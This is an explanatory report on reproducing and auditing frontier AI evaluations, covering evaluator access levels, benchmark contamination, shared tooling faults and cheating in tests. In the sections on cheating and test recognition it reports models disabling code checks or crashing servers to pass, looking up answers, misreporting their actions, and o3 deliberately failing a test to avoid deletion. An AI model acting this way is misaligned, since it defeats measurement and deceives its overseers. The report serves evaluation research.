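US CAISI has also produced a template for evaluation reports. The Canadian institute expects more evaluators to adopt such templates, but warns that a rigid format could encourage people to game it. A standard form would make omissions easier to notice, but evaluators would still need to attach or link to the outputs behind a score.

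Under Qin and Tong's proposal, what must be published depends on what is being checked. A list of passes and failures is enough to check which of two models solved more tasks. To check whether the scorer marked those tasks correctly, an outsider needs the answers or a record of the sandbox's final state. This limits how much has to be published, which matters most for tests with large datasets or many gigabytes of sandbox files.

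### The minimum for each kind of check

What an evaluator needs to publish depends on which kind of reproducibility they want to offer:

- For a rerun, outsiders need the test items and a fixed version of the code, including the scaffold, the scorer and the sandbox. They also need the versions of all software packages, the names and versions of the tested model and any judge, and every setting and limit. Both models must still be available.
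- For a replication, another team needs a precise description of what the test measures, how the original team elicited the model's abilities, how much computing it allowed and how it calculated the score. It also needs the original score with its margin of error. The code and the marks for each item make a disagreement much easier to explain, but a team can write its own test without them.
- For claim replay, a checker needs the exact claim, the original result for each item and attempt, the rule for missing results, and the code or formula that produced the published figure. To check the marking as well, they need the model's answers and either the judge's records or enough of the sandbox's final state to repeat the scoring.

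## What can an independent auditor do with open tools?

The checks described so far start with a test that somebody else has run. But an auditor often has to find out whether a company's claim about its model is true, which may require running new tests. Open tools cover part of that work. Inspect provides a tested framework and a common format, and Inspect Evals provides ready-made benchmarks, so an auditor can start testing on the first day.

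Open tools supply only part of what an audit needs. The auditor also needs access to the model, ideally before its release, and information about how the company trained and tested it. The work takes time, computing power and experts who can judge, for example, whether an answer about a virus is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. The auditor must also be free to publish the findings. The company under audit controls most of these things.

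### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what auditors can do with the model, what the company tells them and how long they have. It combines these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before. The last two columns of the table apply these levels to an auditor using Inspect.

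| Level | What the company provides | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, including the model's reasoning; versions without safety training or filters; brief statements about the company's own tests | That the model can do something, and how it scores under stated conditions | That the model can't do something |
| AL2 | Further training of the model, control over how it picks words, the probability of each word, and a detailed account of the company's test methods | A better estimate of the most the model can do | Whether the company's stored answers support its claims |
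| AL3 | The model's internal workings, details of its training data, and the company's full test reports and transcripts | Whether the company's stored answers support its claims | That no dangerous ability remains hidden |

AL1 provides all the access that Inspect normally needs. If an agent breaks into a practice server and the log shows how, the auditor has proved that the model can do it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because the auditor may have chosen a poor prompt or scaffold. Yet companies' safety claims are often about what a model can't do, for instance that it stays below some danger threshold. Charnock and colleagues add that prompting alone can't cover the vast range of possible inputs and has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

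At AL2 the auditor can train the model further on examples of a task and then rerun the Inspect test. A large jump in the score would suggest that the first test underestimated what the model could do, perhaps because it had refused or held back. Word probabilities make some scores more precise. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 60 per cent of the time. Ten attempts give an estimate with a standard error of about 15 points, while the probabilities give the 60 per cent directly. Using them removes the part of the variance in Miller's formula that comes from the model's random choices. They help little with agents, whose success depends on thousands of words and on what their tools return.

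Most of the extra work at AL3 happens outside Inspect, in software that reads or alters the model's internal calculations. Researchers have used such methods to find harmful behaviour that prompting missed, but only in models with downloadable weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator has yet tried them on a closed model.

AL3 is also the first level at which an auditor receives the company's transcripts, which claim replay requires. This is partly because the levels bundle different kinds of access together. A company can hand over transcripts without revealing anything about the model's internal workings, and Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix levels in this way. At AL1 the auditor has to rely on the company's word. For example, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR didn't have those results to compare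 with its own.

Companies often give outside testers less than the minimum of 20 business days required by AL1, the lowest level. UK AISI and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones in that time, so they rely on existing tools and public benchmarks. Open software is therefore most useful to auditors who are short of time, although it can't provide the deeper tests they had no time to write.

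### What a laboratory in Shanghai did without special access

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) shows how much a well-equipped outsider can do. The laboratory tested 18 models from seven other developers for risks such as hacking, manipulation and self-replication. It ran most of the general benchmarks on OpenCompass, another open-source framework, and used Inspect for GAIA, the USACO programming-contest problems and the Cybench hacking exercises.

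The laboratory reached the five closed models through paid services available to any customer. It ran most of the 13 open models on its own eight Nvidia A100 processors and used hosted services for the largest. Its access to the closed models was less than AL1, because an auditor using these services sees a model only after release and with the company's safeguards on. Those safeguards may cause the model to refuse a task that it is able to do.

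On GAIA, the laboratory used Inspect's standard ReAct agent, allowed 75 messages and counted a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. OpenAI's o4-mini came first with 61.2 per cent. On Cybench, each model tried all 40 tasks once, with up to three answers per task and a limit of 30 messages, or about 15 exchanges with the computer. The laboratory listed these settings by their Inspect names and left the rest at their defaults. Another team could therefore copy most of the set-up in a few lines, but it would need to know which version of Inspect the defaults came from.

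DeepSeek-R1 solved ten of the Cybench tasks (25 per cent), and three other models, including o4-mini, solved nine each (22.5 per cent). The standard error is about seven percentage points, so the difference between these top models is too small to rank them.

Shanghai AI Lab also published a chart that shows each model's outcome on every task and, for each failure, the limit that ended the attempt. Most evaluations in Qin and Tong's census lacked this kind of record. The published percentages add up to 90 solved tasks, which matches the total the laboratory gives elsewhere. Readers can therefore check the arithmetic, but they would need the transcripts to see how a model reached its answer.

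The laboratory concluded that no model had crossed its "yellow line", an early warning level for hacking. But the chart shows that even strong models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 often failed because they reached the message limit. The laboratory takes this to mean that the tasks were too hard for them, though some might have succeeded with a higher limit. Because Inspect is open software, anyone with access to the models could have raised the limit to check.

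The laboratory could reuse its tests on later models. For a February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and expanded the laboratory's own set of simulated cyberattacks to 32 environments.

### A proposed rule for scientific papers

An outsider can buy access to a released model but not to the evidence behind a company's safety claims. In May 2026, four computer scientists at Oxford proposed that NeurIPS, one of the main academic conferences on machine learning, use peer review to obtain some of that evidence (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). They argue that the field holds safety claims to a looser standard than ordinary benchmark results, when it should do the reverse.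 Researchers can usually rerun a benchmark result, but a company may report in a few sentences that its model gives no dangerous help with weapons, without describing the test.

The rule would cover papers which argue that a frontier model is safe enough, below a threshold of concern or adequately protected. It would also cover any paper that tests for certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking, whatever the result. Authors would list each safety claim, say exactly which version of the system they tested and under what conditions, and assign the claim to one of three tiers:

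- In Tier 1, the default, they publish the prompts, code, marking rules and model version, so that others can rerun the test.
- In Tier 2, for material that would be dangerous to publish, they show it to a confidential panel or to approved auditors. The reviewers then state publicly whether the evidence is adequate.
- In Tier 3, for material that they can't show even in confidence, they may mention the result as background. They may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

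The Tier 1 minimum supports a rerun but not claim replay, because it doesn't include the model's original answers. The confidential Tier 2 package may be more useful for checking an old result. Vishwarupe and colleagues' invented example of a Tier 2 submission includes the score for each of 2,400 prompts.

Vishwarupe and colleagues' main example of the problem is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment, and UK AISI and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute published independent evaluations. But Anthropic had redacted key sections of its risk report, and its capability tests relied substantially on internal methods. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that third parties still could not reproduce the safety-relevant claims. They chose this case because they consider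 it the most cooperative disclosure currently observable.

The outside tests were still valuable, because such tests can support or undermine a company's conclusion even if nobody can rebuild the company's figures. UK AISI tested the model's hacking ability itself, which is closer to replication than to claim replay. An auditor who has Inspect but can't access the model can neither run such tests nor rebuild the figures.

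The proposed rule might not have changed anything about Mythos Preview, because it would apply to Anthropic's claims only if Anthropic submitted them to NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies do submit their most significant technical work, because peer review gives it a legitimacy that corporate reports lack. That is plausible for new research methods but less so for a decision to release a model, which a company is unlikely to delay for a conference.

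### Reasons to refuse

Security is the most serious reason for a company to refuse deeper access. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out a closed model's size and parts of its design. An auditor who tests a model's safeguards will also collect methods for getting round them, and a leak would help attackers. Commercial secrecy is a related concern, because training data and agent scaffolds can be very valuable to a competitor. An auditor who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

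Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. A company can keep the model on its own servers, give auditors temporary accounts, record what they do, and show them the most sensitive documents only on its premises. They therefore argue that AL2 is already feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and US CAISI several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses, which supports the argument. The argument is weaker for AL3 because cryptographic tools that would let auditors study a model without seeing its secrets are still inefficient for very large computations.

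A non-disclosure agreement, one of the suggested safeguards, protects secrets, but a broad one can defeat the purpose of an audit by stopping the auditor from publishing an unwelcome result. The taxonomy's three aspects of access don't include freedom to publish, so a company could provide everything in AL3 and still keep the findings private.

Critics could also doubt whether a confidential panel would be independent, since few people are qualified to sit on one and many of them know the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would restrict membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, and would exclude anyone who had collaborated with a paper's authors in the past five years. If testing a company's model counts as collaboration, that rule would exclude the institute staff who know the company's systems best. The planned pilot is limited to a panel of five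 to seven people and at most five papers a year, so the conference would soon learn whether it could find enough reviewers.

Companies might stop submitting such papers if the rules became stricter. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that developers already combine public reports, redactions and confidential reviews, and would only have to fit these into a standard form. But developers chose those arrangements themselves, so we can infer little from them about how developers would react to a requirement.

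Even a reproducible result can be misleading, because models can now sometimes tell a test from real use and behave differently. The proposal would require authors to state this uncertainty, which would help readers interpret the claim but wouldn't make the test more realistic.

### What companies promise

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which companies describe how they will test dangerous models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The table shows the results on four criteria that matter to an outside auditor.

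| Commitment | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties replicate tests of dangerous abilities | Anthropic, 50% | OpenAI and Amazon 25%; Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI 10%; five companies 0% |
| Third parties replicate tests of safeguards | Anthropic, 50% | OpenAI 25%; G42 and Cohere 10%; eight companies 0% |
| External auditors are involved | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%; OpenAI and Amazon 50%; Cohere 25%; six companies 10%; Nvidia 0% |
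| Outside evaluators can write their reports without interference | None | All 12 companies 0% |

"Replicate" has a loose meaning here, since a company can meet the first criterion either by having outsiders repeat its tests or by leaving the testing to them. Even so, Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves whether to involve outsiders.

The higher scores for external audits don't mean that auditors will check results. Anthropic limited its reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor working under those terms could confirm that Anthropic had run the tests its policy required without checking whether the scores were right.

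These scores measure written promises, and companies sometimes do more than they promise. All 12 scored zero on non-interference, which means an auditor who fears that a company will suppress an outside report has no published commitment to point to, but doesn't show that any company has suppressed one. The scores may also be out of date for Anthropic, which released a new version of its policy in February 2026, as Stelling and colleagues note in a later revision of the study.

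### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the companies' own promises by imposing duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. The code requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

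Charnock and colleagues read the code as making AL1 the minimum. They say it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluation teams must also receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where this suits the risk and the method. For monitoring after release, evaluators must be able to use the versions with the fewest safeguards and see the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should have the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are similar. The argument is sensible, but a company could dispute it because the code doesn't say this directly.

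The duty to share past results could matter most for claim replay. If "results" includes the model's answers, an evaluator could use them to check a company's figures. Charnock and colleagues expect the code to require only assertions about internal tests at the minimum level. They place full reports and transcripts at AL3, which is beyond current practice.

California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Because the fine depends on what the company has promised, it gives an auditor little help if the developer never promised outside replication in its framework.

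## What happens to a test once its questions and scoring code are public?

Publishing a test makes it easier for auditors to use, but it also makes the questions and scoring code available to the companies under test and their models. This can distort scores in four ways. The questions can enter the training data of later models. An agent with internet access can look up the answers during the test. A model, or the company that trains it, can use knowledge of the scoring code to earn marks without doing the intended task. A model can also recognise a familiar format, infer that it is being tested and behave differently.

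### Questions in the training data

A public test's questions can end up in training data without developers deliberately copying the test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, lists three routes: web pages quote the questions, developers build artificial training examples from them, and public datasets sometimes include them. The K2-Horizon team searched its training data for any run of eight tokens that also appeared in one of 208 benchmarks. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026 per cent of documents contained a match.

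A tiny share of a training corpus can leak an entire test, because the corpus can contain billions of documents and it takes at most 500 to leak every question in a 500-question test. Searches for matching text also miss paraphrased or translated questions, as the K2-Horizon team acknowledges.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used software that compares texts by meaning to search the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded test questions as well as exact copies. They found exact copies of about half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test of logical reasoning. For 78 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a programming test, the data contained at least one text that a judge model rated as equivalent or nearly so. Some of these texts may have arisen independently, since programming exercises often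 resemble one another, and keeping the test secret wouldn't have prevented those matches.

Filtering the training data can make the problem worse. Developers often use a classifier to keep only the best web pages, and some classifiers rate benchmark questions very highly. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French models, gives the example of a developer who keeps the top 5 per cent of documents. A leaked question that passes this filter makes up 20 times as large a share of the remaining data, so it is about 20 times as likely to appear in any training batch.

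How much a leak raises a model's score depends on how heavily the model trains on the leaked questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which researchers trained a small model on about 10,000 clean examples and three copies each of six entire benchmarks. It averaged 53.3 per cent on those benchmarks, against 42.5 per cent for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples alone. But training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2 per cent, so a high score alone doesn't show whether a developer trained the model on the test or trained it better.

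Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on half of a test's questions and measured its score on both halves. On some tests, the score rose by about 20 per cent on both halves, including the one not used in training. Scores on related tests usually didn't improve, which suggests that the model had learned the style of one test rather than a general skill. Publishing part of a test may therefore weaken a held-out set of similar questions, even if nobody leaks the secret part.

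### Why canary strings help only partly

Developers can search their training data for canary strings, which are unique markers placed in tests, and discard every document that contains one. UK AISI requires these strings in its suppliers' agent tests. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, introduced the idea in 2022, and many later tests included its string.

The method works only if developers cooperate. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that it does nothing to stop a developer who wants to train on the test. Even developers who want honest scores may not use it. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. This shows that they trained on text containing the string, but that text may not have included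 test questions, because blog posts about AI evaluation sometimes include the string too.

According to the essay, Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary string and uses other methods to remove benchmark text. The essay describes those methods as weaker. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's filter is stronger, because it removes text containing benchmark questions whether or not the string is there, but said they would use both. Using both seems best, because people often copy a question without its string, and a filter that looks for known questions may miss a transcript that discusses the test in other words. A paraphrase without the string could still escape both filters.

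### Answers on the open web

An agent that can browse the web may find the answers to a test even if it never trained on them. This can happen even if the test came out after the model did.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined agents that search the web and write up what they find. They gave six medical tests to Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba whose searches they could read in full, and distinguished three kinds of leak:

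- The search results point to the benchmark itself, for example to a page that hosts the dataset.
- The agent opens a page with the question, or the passage it came from, but without the answer.
- The agent opens a page with both the question and the correct answer.

Only the last kind consistently helped. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. It got more than nine in ten of these right, and often dropped its own reasoning as soon as it saw the answer.

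Wang and colleagues say that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4 per cent, but the evidence for this figure is weak. It comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. It appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8 per cent) and its score on those where the search results showed no sign of a benchmark (20.8 per cent). The two sets may differ in difficulty. The detector found openly leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions. Unless it missed some, leaks could have added at most about two points to the score.

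A leak doesn't always change the result. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test, but it scored 97 per cent without web access and 99 per cent with it. In a 2026 revision of Claude Opus 4.6's system card (its technical safety report), Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a public test of web research, after finding more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic reran 11 such questions in one set-up with the leaks blocked, the model still got eight right. In a similar check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got only five of 11 right.

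### What US CAISI found in its logs

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of US CAISI reported on a search for cheating in the organization's old logs. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how testers implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. This includes solution contamination, in which the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to earn a high score without doing the intended task. A model can cheat in this sense without breaking an explicit rule or intending to deceive anyone.

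US CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system the institute built with Inspect, in which several models review each transcript. The reviewers receive a list of known ways to cheat on that test, the score, and information about the intended solution. They rate their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and the institute counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful case.

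| Test | What the agents did | Type of cheating | Share of logs with a successful solution due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | Grader gaming | At least 0.2% |
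| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended weakness | Grader gaming | At least 4.8% |

The figures are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases. They are also averages over all the logs for a test, including failed attempts and models that never cheated successfully. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, OpenAI's o4-mini accounted for all five cases of grader gaming. It attempted 498 tasks once each, so those five cases raised its score by one percentage point. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newest models in the study, succeeded by finding answers online.

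The highest rate came from a test that US CAISI keeps private, although some of its tasks also appear in the public CVE-Bench. In this test, an agent has to use a known software weakness to cause a particular effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. The scorer checked for the effect but not for how the agent caused it. US CAISI describes one case in which GPT-4o flooded the server with random data until it went down. Several models found ways to complete the same tasks without using the intended weakness.

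Secrecy alone therefore doesn't fix a weak scorer, because an agent that knows what it has to achieve can find an easier way to do it without reading the scoring code. But the comparison doesn't show that secrecy is useless, because CVE-Bench differs from the public tests in other ways and its internal version has only 15 tasks.

Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one part of the study tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Models also edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores those files before marking.

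UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports a similar search of its tests of hacking ability. All five models sometimes tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. That rate isn't directly comparable with US CAISI's figures, because the British study counted attempts and used a narrower definition, based on the rules and scope of each task. UK AISI says its staff review transcripts by hand and know of no successful cheating in its published capability results.

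Asking the models about it wasn't a reliable check. Their answers didn't consistently disclose what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. US CAISI's *Background* cites work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who gave models versions of common tests that couldn't be solved honestly. Some leading models cheated most of the time, and more capable models generally cheated more often. UK AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks a model's training matters more. Models could pass the tests in the first study only by cheating, which may explain some of the difference.

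### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In US CAISI's examples of grader gaming, the scorer accepted work it should have rejected. SWE-bench Verified also rejected work it should have accepted. OpenAI released this set of 500 software repair problems in August 2024, after experienced engineers had removed faulty problems from an earlier version. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the model can't see during the evaluation, although anyone can find them online.

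In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 problems, the tests demanded one particular way of writing the solution and rejected others that worked.
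- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other seven had various faults.

OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole test. But 82 problems are 16.4 per cent of the 500, so a model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was already 80.9 per cent.

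The audit also found a separate problem with exposure in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second judge to check the strongest cases. OpenAI didn't publish the number of affected tasks or estimate how many points exposure had added to the models' scores.

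Faulty tests and public exposure are different problems, but together they can let a model pass by remembering the solution. One task requires a function called `get_annotation`, but that name appears only in the tests, not in the description. A competent programmer would probably choose another name and fail, while a model that remembers the original repair could pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled a setting that the tests required but the description didn't.

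Keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented only some of this, because its questions come from popular open-source projects and many companies train their models on such code. The fixes and release notes were public before anyone turned them into a test.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the test "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. It uses only the 484 problems it has validated on its own computers.

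### Recognising the test

A model that recognises a test may act more cautiously than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then submitted a set of answers that failed.

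O'Brien also cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. The 80 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes real use for a test, since a model that always suspected a test would identify every one. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, another LessWrong essay, reports that Gemini 3 often believes it is in an evaluation when it isn't.

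Public toolkits could plausibly make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested. Many tests in Inspect use the same standard agent, and hacking exercises often ask for a secret string in a typical format. A model trained on the code and published transcripts may learn to associate these features with testing. None of these studies isolates that effect, so its size is unknown. If it is large, keeping the questions secret won't remove it, because a secret test in a familiar framework can still look like a test. Testers would also have to vary the prompts and tools, which would make their results harder to compare with earlier ones.

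### The case for publishing the scoring code

Outsiders can find faults in a scorer only if they can examine it or its verdicts. The developers of the public version of CVE-Bench, for example, closed several loopholes that let agents pass without exploiting the intended vulnerability, and explained the changes in a blog post. US CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the center was working to adopt these fixes in its internal version.

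Published transcripts also help. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could search a project's saved history for information about later versions of the code. Because the benchmark's public ranking came with transcripts, people could assess how much this had affected the results. US CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators had run the test without internet access, while its own agents had been online. It then decided to run coding tests fully offline and to limit internet use in hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. It acknowledges that these limits make the tests less realistic, because people doing the same work would often use the internet.

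Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its faults soon. SWE-bench Verified was public for about 18 months before OpenAI reported on its 82 faulty problems, and the review took at least six engineers per problem. Many users may have assumed someone else had already checked. But because the tests are public, readers can verify OpenAI's examples for themselves.

The case for publishing the scoring code is stronger than the case for publishing the answers, because a careful scorer should still work when everybody knows how it operates, while a question loses much of its value once models have learned the answer. The two are hard to separate in tests like SWE-bench Verified, where the scoring code reveals details of the solution. Withholding the answers also makes outside checks harder, since US CAISI's reviewer models identified cheating more reliably when they had the intended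 solutions. CAISI suggests that test authors put solutions in a standard format but consider sharing them only on request.

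## What are the risks of sharing the software itself?

An evaluator who keeps every question and solution private may still run the test on software that many other teams use. If that software has a fault, they can all get the same wrong score.

### Faults that every user inherits

In 2025, Abbas and colleagues, who were maintaining Inspect Evals, warned that central collections of tests could become "single points of failure" and spread their errors to everyone who adopted them. They also worried about "evaluation monocultures", in which everybody relies on the same tests and overlooks the same abilities.

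Comparing results doesn't reveal a shared fault. Each team's score has three parts:

score = true score + shared error + the team's own error

Comparing teams' scores doesn't reveal an error that they all share, because it cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Suppose the true score is 60 per cent and a faulty scorer adds four points to every team's result. Five teams might report 63, 64, 64, 64 and 65. The close agreement suggests that each team made few mistakes of its own, but the average is still four points too high. Adding a sixth team that used the same scorer wouldn't correct this.

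Inspect had a fault of this kind until October 2026. Two of its scorers gave full marks whenever processing left the target text empty, as it might if the target were only punctuation. UK AISI corrected both scorers, but the changelog lists no scores from before and after the fix, so the effect on real benchmarks is unknown.

Such a fault can distort a comparison between models. Suppose the targets disappear for 20 of a test's 1,000 questions, and that without the fault a strong model would score 80 per cent and a weak one 30 per cent, both on those 20 questions and on the rest. The fault raises their scores to 80.4 and 31.4 per cent, so every team that runs the test finds a gap of 49 points instead of 50.

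The same release fixed a bug that could have done more damage. When a tester ran several models at once through Inspect's Hugging Face connection, Inspect could answer other requests with the first request's model and settings, so the tester might have credited one model with another's answers. Two teams running the test the same way could have made the same mistake.

The version labels in Inspect Evals give little protection here, because a repair inside Inspect doesn't change the test's own code. Readers also need to compare the Inspect versions in the two logs. Testers can correct old results for the scorer fault by rescoring the stored answers, but they have to rerun the test if the wrong model produced those answers.

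Ported tests have faults of their own. Users told Arcadia Impact (2025), the non-profit that then managed Inspect Evals, that some tests crashed and others failed silently, for example because a tool was badly configured or a model gamed the scorer unnoticed. Some tests stopped working when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of its software. Arcadia warned that such updates can also change how a test behaves without anyone noticing. Silent faults are likely to last longer than crashes, which people usually report because they can't continue.

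US CAISI built its version of Cybench on the Inspect Evals port, so any mistake in the port could have carried over. Two users of that port could get the same score despite such a mistake, so a separate implementation is a better check. The Inspect Evals maintainers say on their SWE-bench Verified page that they track known problems with their scoring. They advise users to rescore their results with the benchmark's original software before comparing them with published ones.

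Few teams can make that comparison for a whole framework. METR could, because it built Vivaria before moving to Inspect, but it is now winding Vivaria down. If an important claim depends on results from one framework, it would be worth paying another team to repeat at least part of the test with different software.

Uniform methods can also mislead evaluators when the code has no bugs. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, and the models' scores rose significantly. Its earlier scores had therefore underestimated what the models could do. If most evaluators used the same weak default scaffold, they would all underestimate dangerous abilities.

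The choice of tests can become uniform too. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* states that the maintainers prefer established tests from major AI companies, credible academic groups or well-known evaluation organisations. They generally reject tests by individuals that nobody else has published or adopted, and they want at least one frontier model's score for comparison. These criteria make sense for ports, which are hard to check without a reference score, but they also favour abilities the field already measures.

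Splitting up the collection wouldn't necessarily reduce errors. According to Arcadia, the alternative for many users was unmaintained research code from separate projects, and a fix to a shared copy reaches everyone who updates. Sharing probably leaves fewer errors overall, but those that remain are more likely to affect several teams at once.

### Who looks after Inspect Evals

How quickly a shared fault gets fixed depends on the maintainers. Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a set of examples for Inspect and officially launched in November. From January 2025, UK AISI paid Arcadia to manage it. By that autumn Arcadia had delivered work worth about £110,000, often paying contractors from its own budget to keep up with the work.

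Arcadia expected £53,000 from UK AISI for September to November 2025. It had asked for enough money to expand its team from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3. Instead, UK AISI's budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax in the price reduced the team to the equivalent of 1.2.

Arcadia had promised to respond to bug reports and proposed code changes within three days. To do so in more than 80 per cent of cases, it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, but it expected to have fewer than 45, so it asked for $50,000 in bridge funding on Manifund. It said that without the money it would have to cut its managers' or engineers' time, and that cutting the engineers' time would nearly stop most reviews and repairs.

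Donors on Manifund provided the full $50,000. Two of them, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, said a larger funder should support the project in the long term. The sum is small for software that UK AISI, US CAISI and METR all used, and Arcadia listed testing models before release among the software's uses.

The shortage affected more than response times. Arcadia said it had no capacity to check proactively that tests met users' needs. Maintainers who only respond to reports will fix the faults that users notice, so they are least likely to fix silent ones.

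Some work on Inspect itself has depended on even shorter grants. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* describes a developer's work on new features. Meridian Labs based its Inspect Harbor package on part of that work, and Inspect Evals now refers users to the package for tests such as Terminal-Bench 2.0. The developer asked for another $10,000 to cover the next month while looking for long-term funding.

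Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* records that by September 2026 the package's maintainer was Generality Labs, a London non-profit that builds tools for evaluating frontier AI. The package's AISI listing from November still names the institute as the author but names no current funder. Users might therefore assume that the institute still funds or checks the tests, although the listing is not evidence of either.

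The way new tests enter the collection has also changed. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains why the maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests on 8 May 2026. The collection had grown to more than 120 evaluations in one package. Fixing the version of every library would have kept results stable but caused conflicts between tests that needed different versions. Thorough checks would have made the tests more reliable but discouraged contributors.

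Inspect Evals now lists new tests in a register, where each entry points to a specific version of the code in the author's own repository. The table shows how this changed quality control.

| | Before 8 May 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Home of a new test's code | The Inspect Evals package | The author's repository |
| Standards for validity and scoring | Required | Advisory |
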